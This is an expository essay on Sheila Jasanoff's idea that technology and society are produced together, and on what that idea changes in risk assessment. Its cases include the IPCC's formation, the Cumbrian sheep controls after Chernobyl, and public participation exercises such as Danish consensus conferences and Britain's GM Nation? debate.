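# Co-production of technology and society as a framework for assessing technological risk

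## What does it mean to say that technology and society are produced together?

Co-production is the idea that a society's knowledge and machines take shape in the same process as its institutions and ways of life, so that neither simply causes the other. The idea comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how people make, use and govern science and technology. *States of Knowledge* (Jasanoff, 2004) is its best-known statement. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard professor trained in law, edited the book and wrote its two opening chapters and its afterword. The eleven chapters in between apply the idea to cases as different as elephant conservation and the cross-examination of DNA experts.

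STS has always contained two lines of work, which Jasanoff (2016) describes in *The Floating Ampersand* as linked but separate. Some scholars study science and technology as social institutions in their own right, and others study how science and technology relate to outside institutions such as the law. Co-production needs both, because if the laboratory and the law around it form together, nobody can fully explain one without the other.

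### Determinism and constructivism

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society mostly adapts to it. The standard example is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, the modern debate starts from that remark. In the strong form of the claim, technology determines the social order, so people have little to decide. In the weak form, a technology makes some social arrangements easier and others harder, but other causes also shape society.

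The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Jasanoff quotes, made a similar distinction in 1986. In his strong version, a technical system requires particular social conditions to operate. In his weak version, the system is strongly compatible with certain political relationships but could exist without them. Nuclear power would be an example of the strong version if reactors do need closed and rather illiberal organisations to run them.

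Winner's distinction concerns what a technology requires once it exists, and leaves open where it came from. The historical evidence on origins counts against determinism. Smith reports that historians who have looked closely at the origins of technologies generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control. The two findings are compatible, since people may choose to build a reactor and then discover that it narrows their later choices. Determinism still has scholarly defenders, including the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has argued for a qualified form of it.

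Social constructivism, by contrast, explains accepted facts and successful technologies by social processes as well as by nature or technical merit. Early constructivists tended to attribute the outcomes of scientific controversies to bargaining among interest groups. Jasanoff describes herself as a constructivist in an interview with Social Science Bites (2022), but she thinks the phrase "socially constructed" has done harm.

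Jasanoff's theoretical objection to the phrase "social construction" is that it makes society the cause and nature the effect, which careful scholars in the field had never claimed. The practical objection is that it stops inquiry too soon. An analyst who explains a scientific result by "interests", "capital" or "the state" takes that item as given and does not ask where it came from. But a chemical company's interest in defending a pesticide, for example, depends partly on what toxicologists have found out about it. Jasanoff notes that Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar dropped the word "social" from the subtitle of their well-known laboratory study between the 1979 and 1986 editions to avoid suggesting that society was the cause. The change did not prevent the "science wars" of the 1990s, in which defenders of science accused the field of treating knowledge as merely social or political.

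### The thesis and its two strands

Jasanoff proposes that the ways in which people know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". This is a stronger claim than that science and society influence each other. If they only influenced each other, an analyst could describe the technology and the society separately, then trace the effects of each on the other. Jasanoff denies that they can be described separately, because society cannot function without knowledge, which in turn cannot exist without social support. She makes the same claim, even more forcefully, about technology. Most of the choices she has in mind are collective and old, and few people remember making them.

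The historian William Storey's account of sugar cane in colonial Mauritius shows how a technology and a society can be produced together. In the 1920s and 1930s, small planters grew a high-yielding cane called Uba. The factories paid for cane by weight, which suited the planters, although Uba yielded less sucrose than the varieties on the large estates. In 1937, after years of low sugar prices, the factories announced that they would pay 15 per cent less for Uba. The planters rioted and the economy came to a standstill. The British government gave the rioters new hybrid canes, which yielded so well that the dispute became moot. It also set up a board to arbitrate between factories and planters. The board stopped unlawful deductions from the planters' pay, but its chemists showed that the small planters' canes contained less sucrose, which strengthened the case for paying them less.

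The new cane, the price, the board and the chemical test came as a package that settled who had authority over sugar. A determinist could say that the new cane brought peace, and a constructivist could say that the riot brought the new cane. Each would be right about half of the story, but neither would easily notice the package or how it settled authority.

Latour formally introduced the term co-production in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1993), and his ideas underlie the strand of work that Jasanoff calls constitutive. This strand examines how new things come into being for a society and how people come to class them as natural or social. One example is Dolly, the sheep that Scottish researchers cloned in the 1990s. She threatened nobody's livelihood or security, yet presidents and prime ministers reacted within days of the news, before other scientists had repeated the work. People eventually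 treated her as another product of animal husbandry, an existing category that made her manageable. In Latour's view, this kind of sorting creates the border between nature and society. Jasanoff values the insight but finds surprisingly little politics in his account, because he says little about who wins and loses from the sorting or why different cultures sort differently.

Scholars in the interactional strand study what happens when claims to knowledge conflict across an established boundary between science and politics. Their model is *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), by Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, which examines the dispute between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes in seventeenth-century England. Boyle offered experiments with an air pump as a source of reliable facts. Hobbes objected that the authority of the experiment rested on the authority of the experimenter. To answer him,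 Boyle and his colleagues had to settle whose testimony counted, which in a country just out of civil war was also a question of who could claim power. The dispute over Mauritian canes belongs to this strand too, because planters, factories and officials agreed on what a cane was but fought over its value.

### How climate became a global object

Jasanoff raises the objection that co-production explains very little if everything shapes everything else. She replies that it follows recognisable paths, and names four sites where scholars keep finding it: the making of identities, institutions, discourses and representations. Identities include the expert and the patient. Institutions store knowledge and settle disputes by routine. Discourses are the languages in which people describe a new thing and argue about it, and representations are the models, maps and measures through which they see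 it. Clark Miller's chapter on climate change, in the same collection, has material on all four.

Representation comes first in time. For most of the twentieth century, meteorologists treated climate as the sum of weather. As late as 1978, Robert White, who headed the US National Weather Service, defined it as the statistics of weather over periods of two weeks or more. On this view, a change in climate consists of many local changes. The US National Academy of Sciences reasoned this way in 1966, when it noted that even the more extreme estimates of warming from carbon dioxide came to a few degrees, and that past natural changes had been catastrophic in some places without halting the advance of civilisation.

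Scientists had been building computer models of the whole atmosphere since the 1960s, and these gradually replaced this picture with one of climate as a single system of air, oceans, ice and vegetation. Human emissions could put the whole system at risk. The Academy still resisted this view in 1983, though its position lost within five years. It argued in a report that year that the carbon dioxide problem looked intractable when treated as global pollution, but that, treated as a set of local changes, it would be one of many stresses to which people adapt.

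The expected warming had not grown in the meantime, but people had come to judge its harm on a different scale. Miller compares the few degrees expected in 1966 with the later international estimate of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius for a doubling of carbon dioxide. In November 1990 Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the Second World Climate Conference that only action affecting every individual on the planet would forestall global catastrophe. Catastrophic risk now usually means the risk of harm on a global or civilisational scale. Tolba saw such a risk in carbon dioxide, which the Academy had not seen in 1966. He did not warn of existential risk, which is the narrower risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Authors differ over what counts as such a loss.

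The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) emerged together with the new picture of climate. Two UN bodies set it up in November 1988, and its role was still largely unsettled at its first meeting. The United States treated it as a policymaking body and sent more than twenty people, led by a State Department official. Germany's weather service, which was not responsible for climate, passed its invitation to a research committee, which sent one academic. He soon contacted the German embassy to ask for a diplomat. The meeting produced a compromise that gave government delegates the final word on every report and gave scientists a peer-review procedure for the working group on climate science.

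This mixture gave the panel authority. Its 1992 supplement listed 118 scientists from 22 countries as authors or contributors and a further 380 as reviewers, and delegates from 47 countries agreed on the text. Claims about the whole planet were easier to believe from a body that could say it represented most of it. Miller argues that the panel also depended on such claims, because governments had little reason to create a global body for a problem they saw as local.

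Discourse that separated "science" from "politics" helped shape the IPCC. Tolba wanted the IPCC to negotiate the climate treaty. Developing countries objected that poverty, development and access to technology were political matters, and they secured a separate negotiating committee under the UN General Assembly. Once the panel no longer appeared to have the power to make political decisions, they criticized it less, and the scientists were able to extend peer review to the other working groups.

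In 1991 two Indian writers, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, argued that carbon from a subsistence farmer's rice paddy should not count in the same way as carbon from luxury consumption. Jasanoff recalls their manifesto in a 2014 interview, Future Earth's *To be inclusive, you need more voices*. She points out that the term "luxury emissions" combines a word from physics with a social judgement, which the IPCC's value-neutral treatment of carbon had not allowed for.

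The identities at stake were those of the expert and the global citizen. The panel presented its experts as politically neutral, and by describing a single climate it defined everyone as an inhabitant of one endangered planet. In 1989 a task force considered how to bring in more people from developing countries, but its members could not agree on whom to include. Their proposals reflected different ideas of the panel's purpose. Some wanted specialists with knowledge of southern climates. Others wanted generalists with access to ministers, or well-known figures whose presence would make the reports credible at home.

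Miller also shows where the arrangement was weak. During the second assessment, calculations of the cost of climate change valued lives in developing countries at a tenth of the value of lives in the West. The careful border between science and politics also allowed the administration of George W. Bush to formally accept the panel's scientific conclusions and still reject the Kyoto Protocol as a political matter.

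Miller's documents and interviews show that the picture of the climate and climate politics changed together, and they make it hard to believe that either would have taken the same form alone. They do not measure how much of the change came from better science. The models were an advance in physics as well as a new way of framing the problem, and a reader may reasonably suspect that the physics caused much of the change. The chapter does not rule this out, and it does not imply that the warming is invented.

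### Research with users

Co-production has other meanings outside STS, and many people would have one of these in mind if they called the IPCC co-production simply because it brings scientists and governments together. In sustainability research, the word usually means that scholars and the people affected by a problem define the questions and the evidence together. *Principles for knowledge co-production in sustainability research* (2020), which concerns work by academics and non-academics, starts from the suggestion, common among funders and science organisations, that such research is the most effective kind. In public administration, since Elinor Ostrom's work, the word has meant that citizens help to produce a public service. *Co-Producing Sustainability* (Wyborn, Datta and colleagues, 2019) presents these definitions alongside those from STS.

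Jasanoff calls collaborative co-production, such as a project that consults farmers about drought, "Miramax co-production", after the long list of contributors at the end of a film. She told Future Earth that co-production in her own sense goes on in the world "like it or not" and is not a strategy for getting a sound result. It would include the work of a weapons laboratory that consults nobody, where she would ask what kind of state and secrecy developed along with the weapon.

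Miller and Wyborn, in *Co-production in global sustainability*, find the theoretical differences between the two traditions "more apparent than real" and try to build a common foundation for people who design co-production projects. Jasanoff herself allows for some connection, since people who learn that knowledge and social order form together may begin to act on it deliberately. The distinction still matters for judging a risk, because evidence that a workshop produced useful knowledge doesn't support the general thesis that knowledge and social order form together, and someone can accept that thesis without thinking that more participation always improves a decision.

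### What the idiom claims to do

Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting complicated events, rather than a full theory with lawlike consistency and predictive power. She rejects the view that science is a by-product of social and political interests, which is the reading that critics of the field most often attack, and also the view that science simply mirrors nature. She writes that the idiom calls for illustration more than proof. The drawback is that, although a good example makes the idiom more persuasive, it is hard to say what a counterexample would look like.

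Her chapter "Ordering Knowledge, Ordering Society" asks whether the approach can explain, guide or predict. She is most confident that it can explain. She gives up looking for single causes, and with them the separation of cause from effect that much social science relies on. Instead, she expects to answer questions about how things happen, such as how climate or an endangered species comes to be recognised as an object of concern, or how some people come to count as experts on it. Comparing cases supports such answers better than a single case can, because it shows the difference the social setting makes. John Carson's chapter in the same book, for example, compares intelligence testing in France and the United States. The test came from France but took root in America, where schooling was decentralised and there was a need for an apparently objective way to sort citizens. French schools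 already ranked pupils by common, state-run standards.

She is more careful about norms. She asks whether the approach can give guidance, or at least help people criticise the arrangements they live under, and she mostly describes the second. Societies make important choices while a technology or a body of knowledge is still new, in how they classify it, standardise it and settle the first disputes about it. The results later look natural, but a historian or sociologist can recover the alternatives that people dropped and so reopen a question that had seemed technical. To judge which option was better, a reader still needs ethical or practical standards from elsewhere.

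Jasanoff admits that prediction is the hardest case, and she doubts that any social science should claim to tell the future. She offers something like the foresight of a good historian, who knows which habits a society tends to fall back on but cannot say what will happen next year. In American politics, for instance, people who distrust one another repeatedly turn to neutral-looking numerical methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. She calls a political community's settled ways of testing public knowledge its civic epistemology. Knowing these habits allows a modest forecast of how a country will argue over the next technology, but not of how likely that technology is to cause a disaster.

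Scholars can study the futures that people are already trying to build. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision, backed by institutions, of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. Brasília, for example, was planned as an ideal modern city, with a monumental centre for the officials who would govern from it. The plan made no provision for the construction workers and their families, and a second, unplanned city grew up beside the first to house them.

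## What does this view change in a risk assessment?

In a risk assessment, an analyst identifies a hazard, estimates how likely it is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, and combines the two estimates. On the usual view, social questions come in only at the end, when officials or politicians decide whether the risk is acceptable. If technology and society form together, these questions come in much earlier, because a technology includes the people who run it, inspect it and live beside it, and the analyst has to make assumptions about them at every step.

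### What each step assumes about people

An example with invented figures makes the assumptions easier to see. Suppose a government wants to know the danger from 100 laboratories that will study a dangerous virus for 20 years.

To identify the hazard, the analyst has to say what would count as harm. An outbreak in the nearest town plainly would count, a technician who catches the virus and recovers at home might or might not, and a panic that empties the town's shops probably would not. Such choices tend to follow what people already worry about. In a 2022 interview with the Harvard Crimson (Iqbal, *Fifteen Questions*), Jasanoff pointed out that people first feared cars because of traffic accidents, although carbon emissions turned out to be the bigger threat. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) similarly notes that regulators saw no need to ask about the long-term effects of many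 chemicals until disasters with substances such as dioxin and PCBs revealed how little anyone knew.

Suppose the analyst next puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 10,000 per laboratory per year. A hundred laboratories running for 20 years make 2,000 laboratory-years. If escapes are independent, the chance of having none is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%.

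For that estimate, the analyst assumed that the staff of every laboratory follow the manual. Suppose instead that staff at a tenth of the laboratories neglect some procedures, for instance by skipping filter checks when they are busy, and that the rate at those laboratories is 1 in 500. The average rate becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002, which is 0.00029, and the chance of at least one escape rises to about 44%. The estimate more than doubles even though the virus and the buildings are unchanged, and those ten laboratories account for over two-thirds of the expected escapes. Conversely, if alert staff contain half of the leaks that the analyst had counted as escapes, the original rate halves and the chance falls to just under 10%.

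Assumptions about operators matter most when a technology moves to another country. In 1984 an American-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate gas that killed thousands of people. The international chemical industry then improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but according to Jasanoff nobody developed a new method for assessing technology transfer between very different industrial cultures. Without one, an analyst can easily apply one country's failure rate to another by assuming that maintenance budgets and inspections are the same in both.

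To estimate consequences, the analyst must decide whose exposure to measure. American regulators of toxic air pollution use a "maximally-exposed person". An expert committee first has to define this person, including whether they live at the factory fence and for how many years. Toxicologists have also tended to test chemicals as if people were exposed to only one at a time, an assumption Jasanoff calls demonstrably wrong. In the laboratory example, an analyst who assumes average health and a nearby hospital will underestimate the harm if the closest neighbours live in a crowded settlement without a clinic.

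Analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size. This makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, but people who worry about catastrophe may reasonably treat the two differently. Analysts also need a common scale to add up different kinds of harm, which is how the IPCC's second assessment came to include unequal values for lives in rich and poor countries.

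In *Keep it complex* (2010), the science policy researcher Andy Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave very small ranges of uncertainty or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and their overlapping ranges could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one of them would get a very misleading idea of how much the experts knew. The comparison does not separate the effect of social assumptions from that of differences in data or method.

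Whether a result is acceptable depends on the question it is meant to answer. Stirling lists several questions that regulators ask, including "is this safe?" and "is this worse than what we have now?". An 18% chance of an escape could be tolerable if the laboratories were likely to prevent a worse epidemic. That risk would be harder to defend if ten laboratories could do most of the same work, because at the same rate per laboratory they would have only about a 2% chance of an escape.

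### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the British sociologist Brian Wynne, is the best-known study of such assumptions in a real emergency. Wynne and his colleagues interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, about the scientific advice they received after the Chernobyl accident. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the damaged reactor onto the British hills. Officials at first said that the caesium would have no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks.

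*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains where the three weeks came from. In May the Ministry of Agriculture had found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Lambs excrete caesium fast enough to halve the concentration in their meat about every 12 days. At that rate, a lamb at 1,500 becquerels would drop below the limit in a week, and even one at 3,300 would drop below it within three weeks.

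The arithmetic was right provided the lambs ate no more caesium. Scientists believed the soil would bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass, as they had observed in lowland clay. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up again, and the sheep kept eating it. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The Food Standards Agency, which later took over the controls, says they covered around 9,800 holdings with more than four million sheep. The controls lasted 26 years, and The Independent reported that near the end they still applied to 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria.

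The soil model was a mistake in natural science, and none of the farmers Wynne quotes had foreseen it. But the way it came about was partly social. Researchers had studied erosion in peaty soils and how deep substances sink in them, but had neglected the chemical movement of caesium. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but that people who thought like physicists dominated the official advice. Wynne treats this as a claim that needs more research. If it is true, some scientists had the missing knowledge and the advisory system failed to use it.

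The farmers knew how a hill farm works. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs longer on the valley pastures, where the grass was cleaner. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. Farmers who followed the advice could lose their compensation for not selling within the set period. One official expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw, but the farmers said sheep would not eat straw.

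The clearest case was an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots and planned to compare the sheep from each. The farmers objected that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead and later quietly gave up the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

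The farmers could have corrected the risk assessment's estimate of exposure, which depended on where the sheep grazed, and its choice of remedy, which depended on what a farm could do. One of them complained that officials thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". Because the farmers were specialists in the matter, the case better supports consulting people with relevant experience than consulting the public in general. Collins and Evans re-examine the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* as part of a theory of kinds of expertise, which they say sometimes favours more public involvement and sometimes less.

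The farmers also had to judge whether to believe the scientists. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex next to the hills, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination amid much secrecy. Scientists responded with a test that compared caesium-137 with caesium-134, which decays much faster and so makes up a smaller share of older contamination. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about ten to one in typical material from Sellafield and two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. Officials presented the test as proof that the caesium came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

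The farmers were therefore right that older contamination mattered, but those who thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong. They could not check the isotope test themselves, so they reasoned from what they could check, such as the secrecy after 1957 and the failed forecast of three weeks. One farmer had also watched an inspector find 13 or 14 of his sheep over the limit, then reduce that to three by testing them again. Wynne argues that this was a rational way to judge experts, and it probably was, although the farmers could not work out from an institution's record which reactor the caesium came from.

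Wynne's evidence comes mainly from interviews held in one region after the event. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review, criticised a book containing his study. But it repeated without dispute his claims that the soil model was false and that the scientists had ignored the farmers' advice on the experiment. Nisbet, who works in radiation protection, relies on Wynne for the farmers' views and agrees that the authorities should have treated the farmers as fellow experts from the start.

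The ban ended because the authorities changed their measure of risk. For over two decades they had classed any sheep above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram as unsafe. In 2010 and 2011 the Food Standards Agency instead estimated the yearly radiation dose to a "representative person", one of the people most exposed through eating the lamb. The result was at most 0.21 millisieverts, below the reference level of 1 millisievert, and the agency lifted the controls in June 2012. Officials' assumptions had led them to badly underestimate how long the caesium would last and to overestimate the danger to consumers. By Nisbet's account, they kept the old limit "without question" long after a better measure of that danger was available.

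### Is this only sensitivity analysis?

A risk analyst could reasonably say that none of this needs a theory of society. Sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input to see how much the result changes, is a standard technique. In the laboratory example, raising the share of careless laboratories from none to a fifth raises the chance of an escape from 18% to about 62%. A competent analyst would run that calculation without having read any STS, and Stirling includes sensitivity analysis among the methods he recommends.

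It is hard to know which assumptions to vary. In June 1986 an analyst could have changed the caesium half-life from 12 days to 10 or 14, and the forecast would still have been a matter of days or weeks. The error was the assumption that lambs would stop taking in caesium, which would not have been listed as an input. Questioning that assumption required knowledge of peat, just as questioning the fenced plots required knowledge of hill sheep. Under the STS account, an analyst would seek out people who know how the system works in practice, especially those nobody has asked.

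STS scholars also ask why a particular assumption stays in use. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* points out that risk calculations can give very different answers under different assumptions, so interested parties have strong incentives to pick the assumptions that give the number they want. A company that wants a licence for a laboratory will prefer to use the escape rate of a well-run laboratory, while a campaigner against the licence will prefer the rate of the worst one. A regulator can use these preferences to decide which figures to check first, though they don't make either figure wrong.

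Co-production adds most when an assessment changes what it assesses. Suppose a ministry accepts the rate of 1 in 10,000, concludes that the laboratories are safe and cuts inspections. The cuts may then lead to the corner-cutting that the figure left out. If the ministry instead believes the 44% estimate and sends in more inspectors, the true chance may fall well below 44%. Similarly, the controls in Cumbria changed the farming they were meant to manage. Once the government let farmers sell contaminated sheep with a paint mark, the price of marked sheep collapsed, and lowland farmers bought them cheaply and resold them at a profit after the caesium had gone. An ordinary sensitivity analysis varies the inputs one by one and does not account for how people will react to the result.

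Some analysts do build more elaborate models that include such reactions, so the difference is mostly in which questions each group habitually asks. STS also cannot show whether a tenth of the laboratories cut corners. That would take inspection records, incident reports or similar evidence, and without it the 44% figure is no better founded than the 18%.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

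Stirling gives a more general reason why varying the inputs is sometimes not enough. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, and identifies four conditions of knowledge.

Under risk, in this narrow sense, analysts know the possible outcomes and have good grounds for their probabilities. This is usually true of road accidents and familiar diseases, and conventional assessment works well for them. Under uncertainty, analysts know the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for their probabilities. For example, the share of careless laboratories is uncertain if nobody has inspected them. Stirling would then set out an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate side by side, each with its assumptions. A government can still choose between options, for example by picking the one it would regret least if its guess about the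 laboratories were wrong.

Ambiguity exists when experts disagree about how to frame the options, benefits or harms. For example, more data on leaks would not settle whether a technician's infection counts as an escape. In 1999, Stirling and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement among leading British science advisers on genetically modified crops. They used multicriteria mapping, a scoring and weighting method that shows how the ranking of the options changes with how people frame them.

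Ignorance means that people do not know all the harms a technology could cause. Certain halogenated hydrocarbons seemed inert and harmless until scientists recognised that they were damaging the ozone layer. No one could have given that harm a probability beforehand, because no one had identified it as a possibility. In such cases, Stirling suggests asking how far the effects could be reversed, whether industry could change direction later, and whether it would be safer to support several technologies at once. These questions matter because of lock-in, where an early choice becomes very hard to reverse. He gives light-water nuclear reactors as one example.

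The same problem can be a case of ignorance for some people and of uncertainty for others. The official advisers of 1986 did not know they were missing anything about caesium in peat, and their forecast treated it as an ordinary risk, with contamination declining at a known rate. For the ecologists who say they warned the government, it was at worst a case of uncertainty.

Stirling wants expert committees to report their disagreements and the reasons for them instead of negotiating a single answer. Civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them when he finally presented them to her. To show that such advice can still lead to decisions, he cites the Bank of England's committee on interest rates, which sets a rate even though it publishes its members' disagreements. The comparison is limited because a central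 bank can correct a bad interest rate at a later meeting, whereas a government cannot reverse the release of a virus.

### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff proposes a set of questions for finding the assumptions in an assessment. She calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and similar predictive methods "technologies of hubris". In her view, these methods focus attention on what analysts already know, exclude people who cannot state their concerns in the experts' terms, and are slow to change when their starting assumptions are criticized. She wants to supplement them with "technologies of humility", which are methods, or settled habits of thought, for dealing with what people cannot predict or control. These concentrate on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

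Framing concerns the purpose of the enterprise. In the invented laboratory example, the government would have to ask what it wants from the research and whether it needs 100 sites to get it. An assessment that begins after the sites have been chosen can compare types of air filter but cannot address either question.

On vulnerability, Jasanoff asks who will be hurt. Analysts usually sort people by physical traits such as age or genetic susceptibility. Jasanoff would add their history, where they live and their social ties, since these affect how well people cope with a disaster. Two towns with the same number of elderly residents could fare very differently in an outbreak if neighbours check on each other in only one of them.

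Distribution is about who benefits. A laboratory's patents may enrich a company in the capital while the town next to the laboratory bears the risk of an escape. Jasanoff admits that governments have had little success taking such matters into account. Europe considered making the social and economic effects of biotechnology a "fourth hurdle" for new products, but dropped the idea after a brief debate.

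Learning from a failure requires knowing its cause, but people may agree that something failed and still disagree about why. After a leak, the managers of a laboratory might blame a careless technician, while the technicians blame a shortage of staff. If only the managers write the report, the next assessment will include better training but leave the shortage unaddressed. Jasanoff would have societies compare such explanations openly rather than settle on a single cause.

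The four questions are useful as a checklist, but they come with no rule for weighing the answers. If a laboratory has an excellent purpose but endangers people who gain nothing from it, the answers alone don't determine whether to build it. Jasanoff presents the questions as a complement to prediction and describes their force as "untested".

### Why countries assess the same crop differently

Countries also differ in which of these questions they ask and which answers they accept. Jasanoff attributes this to their civic epistemologies, or habits of testing public knowledge. According to the introduction to *Sheila Jasanoff* (Jasanoff and Joly, 2019), an interview by the French researcher Pierre-Benoît Joly, these habits are rooted in each country's history and institutions.

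Her main example is biotechnology, which she compares across the United States, Britain and Germany in *Designs on Nature* (2005). American regulators mostly judged a genetically modified crop as a product, and saw little need for special scrutiny if the finished plant closely resembled a conventional one. British regulators treated the process of genetic modification as a reason for caution in itself. German debate extended to the whole programme of state-supported biotechnology and what it might do to society. Although the three countries had access to much the same biology, they differed at the first step of the assessment, identifying the hazard.

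The American, British and German publics also differed in what they found convincing. Americans tended to trust a claim that had survived open challenge by opposing parties, preferably one supported by numbers. The British put more weight on the judgement of experienced people with a record of public service, and the Germans on committees that represented the relevant range of views. A safety finding that satisfied one public could therefore leave another unconvinced, even if both understood the science.

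Some national answers are still better than others. A note in Jasanoff and Joly distinguishes knowledge about modified crops that can count as universal, such as whether a food is toxic, from local knowledge, such as a crop's effect on the surrounding environment and on farming practice. Two countries that disagree about whether the same food poisons people cannot both be right, but they may both be right when they disagree about whether to plant the crop, because their fields and farms are different.

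## How has it given the public a say over technology?

A government's decision to license a herbicide-tolerant crop also affects which weeds survive in the fields, who sells farmers their seed and spray, and whether a neighbouring organic grower can keep the new pollen out of her harvest. Co-production treats these effects as part of the technical choice. STS scholars have used this idea to argue for public participation, on the grounds that people have a claim to take part in a choice that also settles how they will live.

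The claim also depends on the premise that people should have a say over the rules they live under. Most supporters of democracy accept this for laws, and co-production gives them a reason to think of a crop licence or a reactor design as something like a law.

### Reasons for asking the public

The democratic argument for participation is that it gives decisions legitimacy. This holds even if the public knows nothing that the experts don't, just as citizens may vote on a budget without being economists. The epistemic argument is that participation produces better knowledge, as it could have done in Cumbria. This argument doesn't depend on valuing democracy, since even a dictator who wanted an effective sheep policy would have reason to accept it.

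Organisers who care about legitimacy need participants who reflect everyone affected, including people with nothing unusual to contribute, while those who care about knowledge can look for people with relevant experience, such as the hill farmers. Scholars disagree about how far lay people should judge technical questions. Most organisers leave the facts to experts and ask the public about aims and trade-offs.

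Many officials also hope that participation will win acceptance for a decision. *JASANOFF, Sheila*, a profile from Global Social Theory, quotes her on "weak co-production", in which people accept the knowledge "because they've already bought into the making of it". An official who mainly wants acceptance has a reason to keep awkward questions off the agenda, so this motive can work against the other two. The desire for acceptance was part of the background in Britain, where policymakers had long blamed public resistance on ignorance of technical facts. By the early 2000s, according to *The origins of the debate*, they had moved decisively towards engaging with lay people and their values.

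### From Danish panels to responsible innovation

In participatory technology assessment, members of the public help to judge a technology through organised deliberation. Its classic form is the Danish consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created in the mid-1980s, held the first one in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Danes adapted the format from American medical research, where specialists held conferences to agree on the best treatment for a disease, and replaced the specialists with lay people.

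The board either invited a random sample of the population or advertised in newspapers, and asked anyone interested to write a letter about themselves. From the replies it picked about 15 people of mixed age, sex, education, occupation and region, leaving out anyone with a professional stake in the subject. The panel spent two weekends reading background papers and drafting questions, and it helped choose the experts. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The experts gave their answers and the panel questioned them. The panel then withdrew to write a report that all its members could accept. On the last day, the experts could correct factual errors in the report but not its conclusions, and the panel presented it to politicians and journalists.

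Because the panel wrote its own questions, a sponsor could not easily impose a narrow agenda. But the demand for consensus could hide the kind of disagreement that Stirling wants committees to report. The first conference did influence the Danish parliament, which kept research on genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology programme, as the panel had wanted. The board's close ties to parliament probably helped. The board lost its statutory status in 2012 and carried on as a foundation.

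Participants in a consensus conference judge a technology from outside, sometimes after engineers have finished most of the design. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but that by the time the effects are clear, lock-in has made change expensive. Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers and officials developed in the 1980s, tries to influence the design while it can still be changed. Its practitioners bring together designers, companies, regulators and likely users, and often give them scenarios to debate. For example, engineers with a prototype hospital sensor might learn from nurses that its alarm would go off all night, and fix it before the hospital bought the sensors.

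In the 2000s, David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University developed anticipatory governance, mainly for nanotechnology. It combines foresight, public engagement and "integration". Foresight means working through several plausible futures, because its advocates doubt that anyone can predict the right one. Integration means placing social scientists in laboratories to ask researchers about their choices as they make them.

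Responsible innovation turns these ideas into demands on researchers and their funders. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out the best-known version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), and Britain's engineering research council adopted a similar one. Under this framework, researchers should anticipate what their work might lead to, including unintended uses, reflect on their own purposes and assumptions, and engage with the public and other outsiders. They should then respond by changing the work or even stopping it. This last demand is the hardest to meet, because a laboratory can hold workshops without changing its plans.

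### GM Nation?

In 2003 Britain held a national debate, GM Nation?, before deciding whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified crops. Its official objective was to inform the government about the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level" (quoted in Gaskell, *Science policy and society*, 2004). A steering board independent of ministers organised the debate (FoodNavigator, *GM Nation?*, 2003). The government also commissioned a science review and an economic assessment. The regional events ran from 3 June to 18 July. The Independent reported 675 public meetings and 36,557 feedback forms, as well as focus groups and emails.

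The board's September report gave seven key messages. People were generally uneasy about the technology, and their concern grew as they learned more about it. According to press reports collected by the campaign site GMWatch in *Debates on GM criticised*, the board concluded that more than four in five people opposed the crops.

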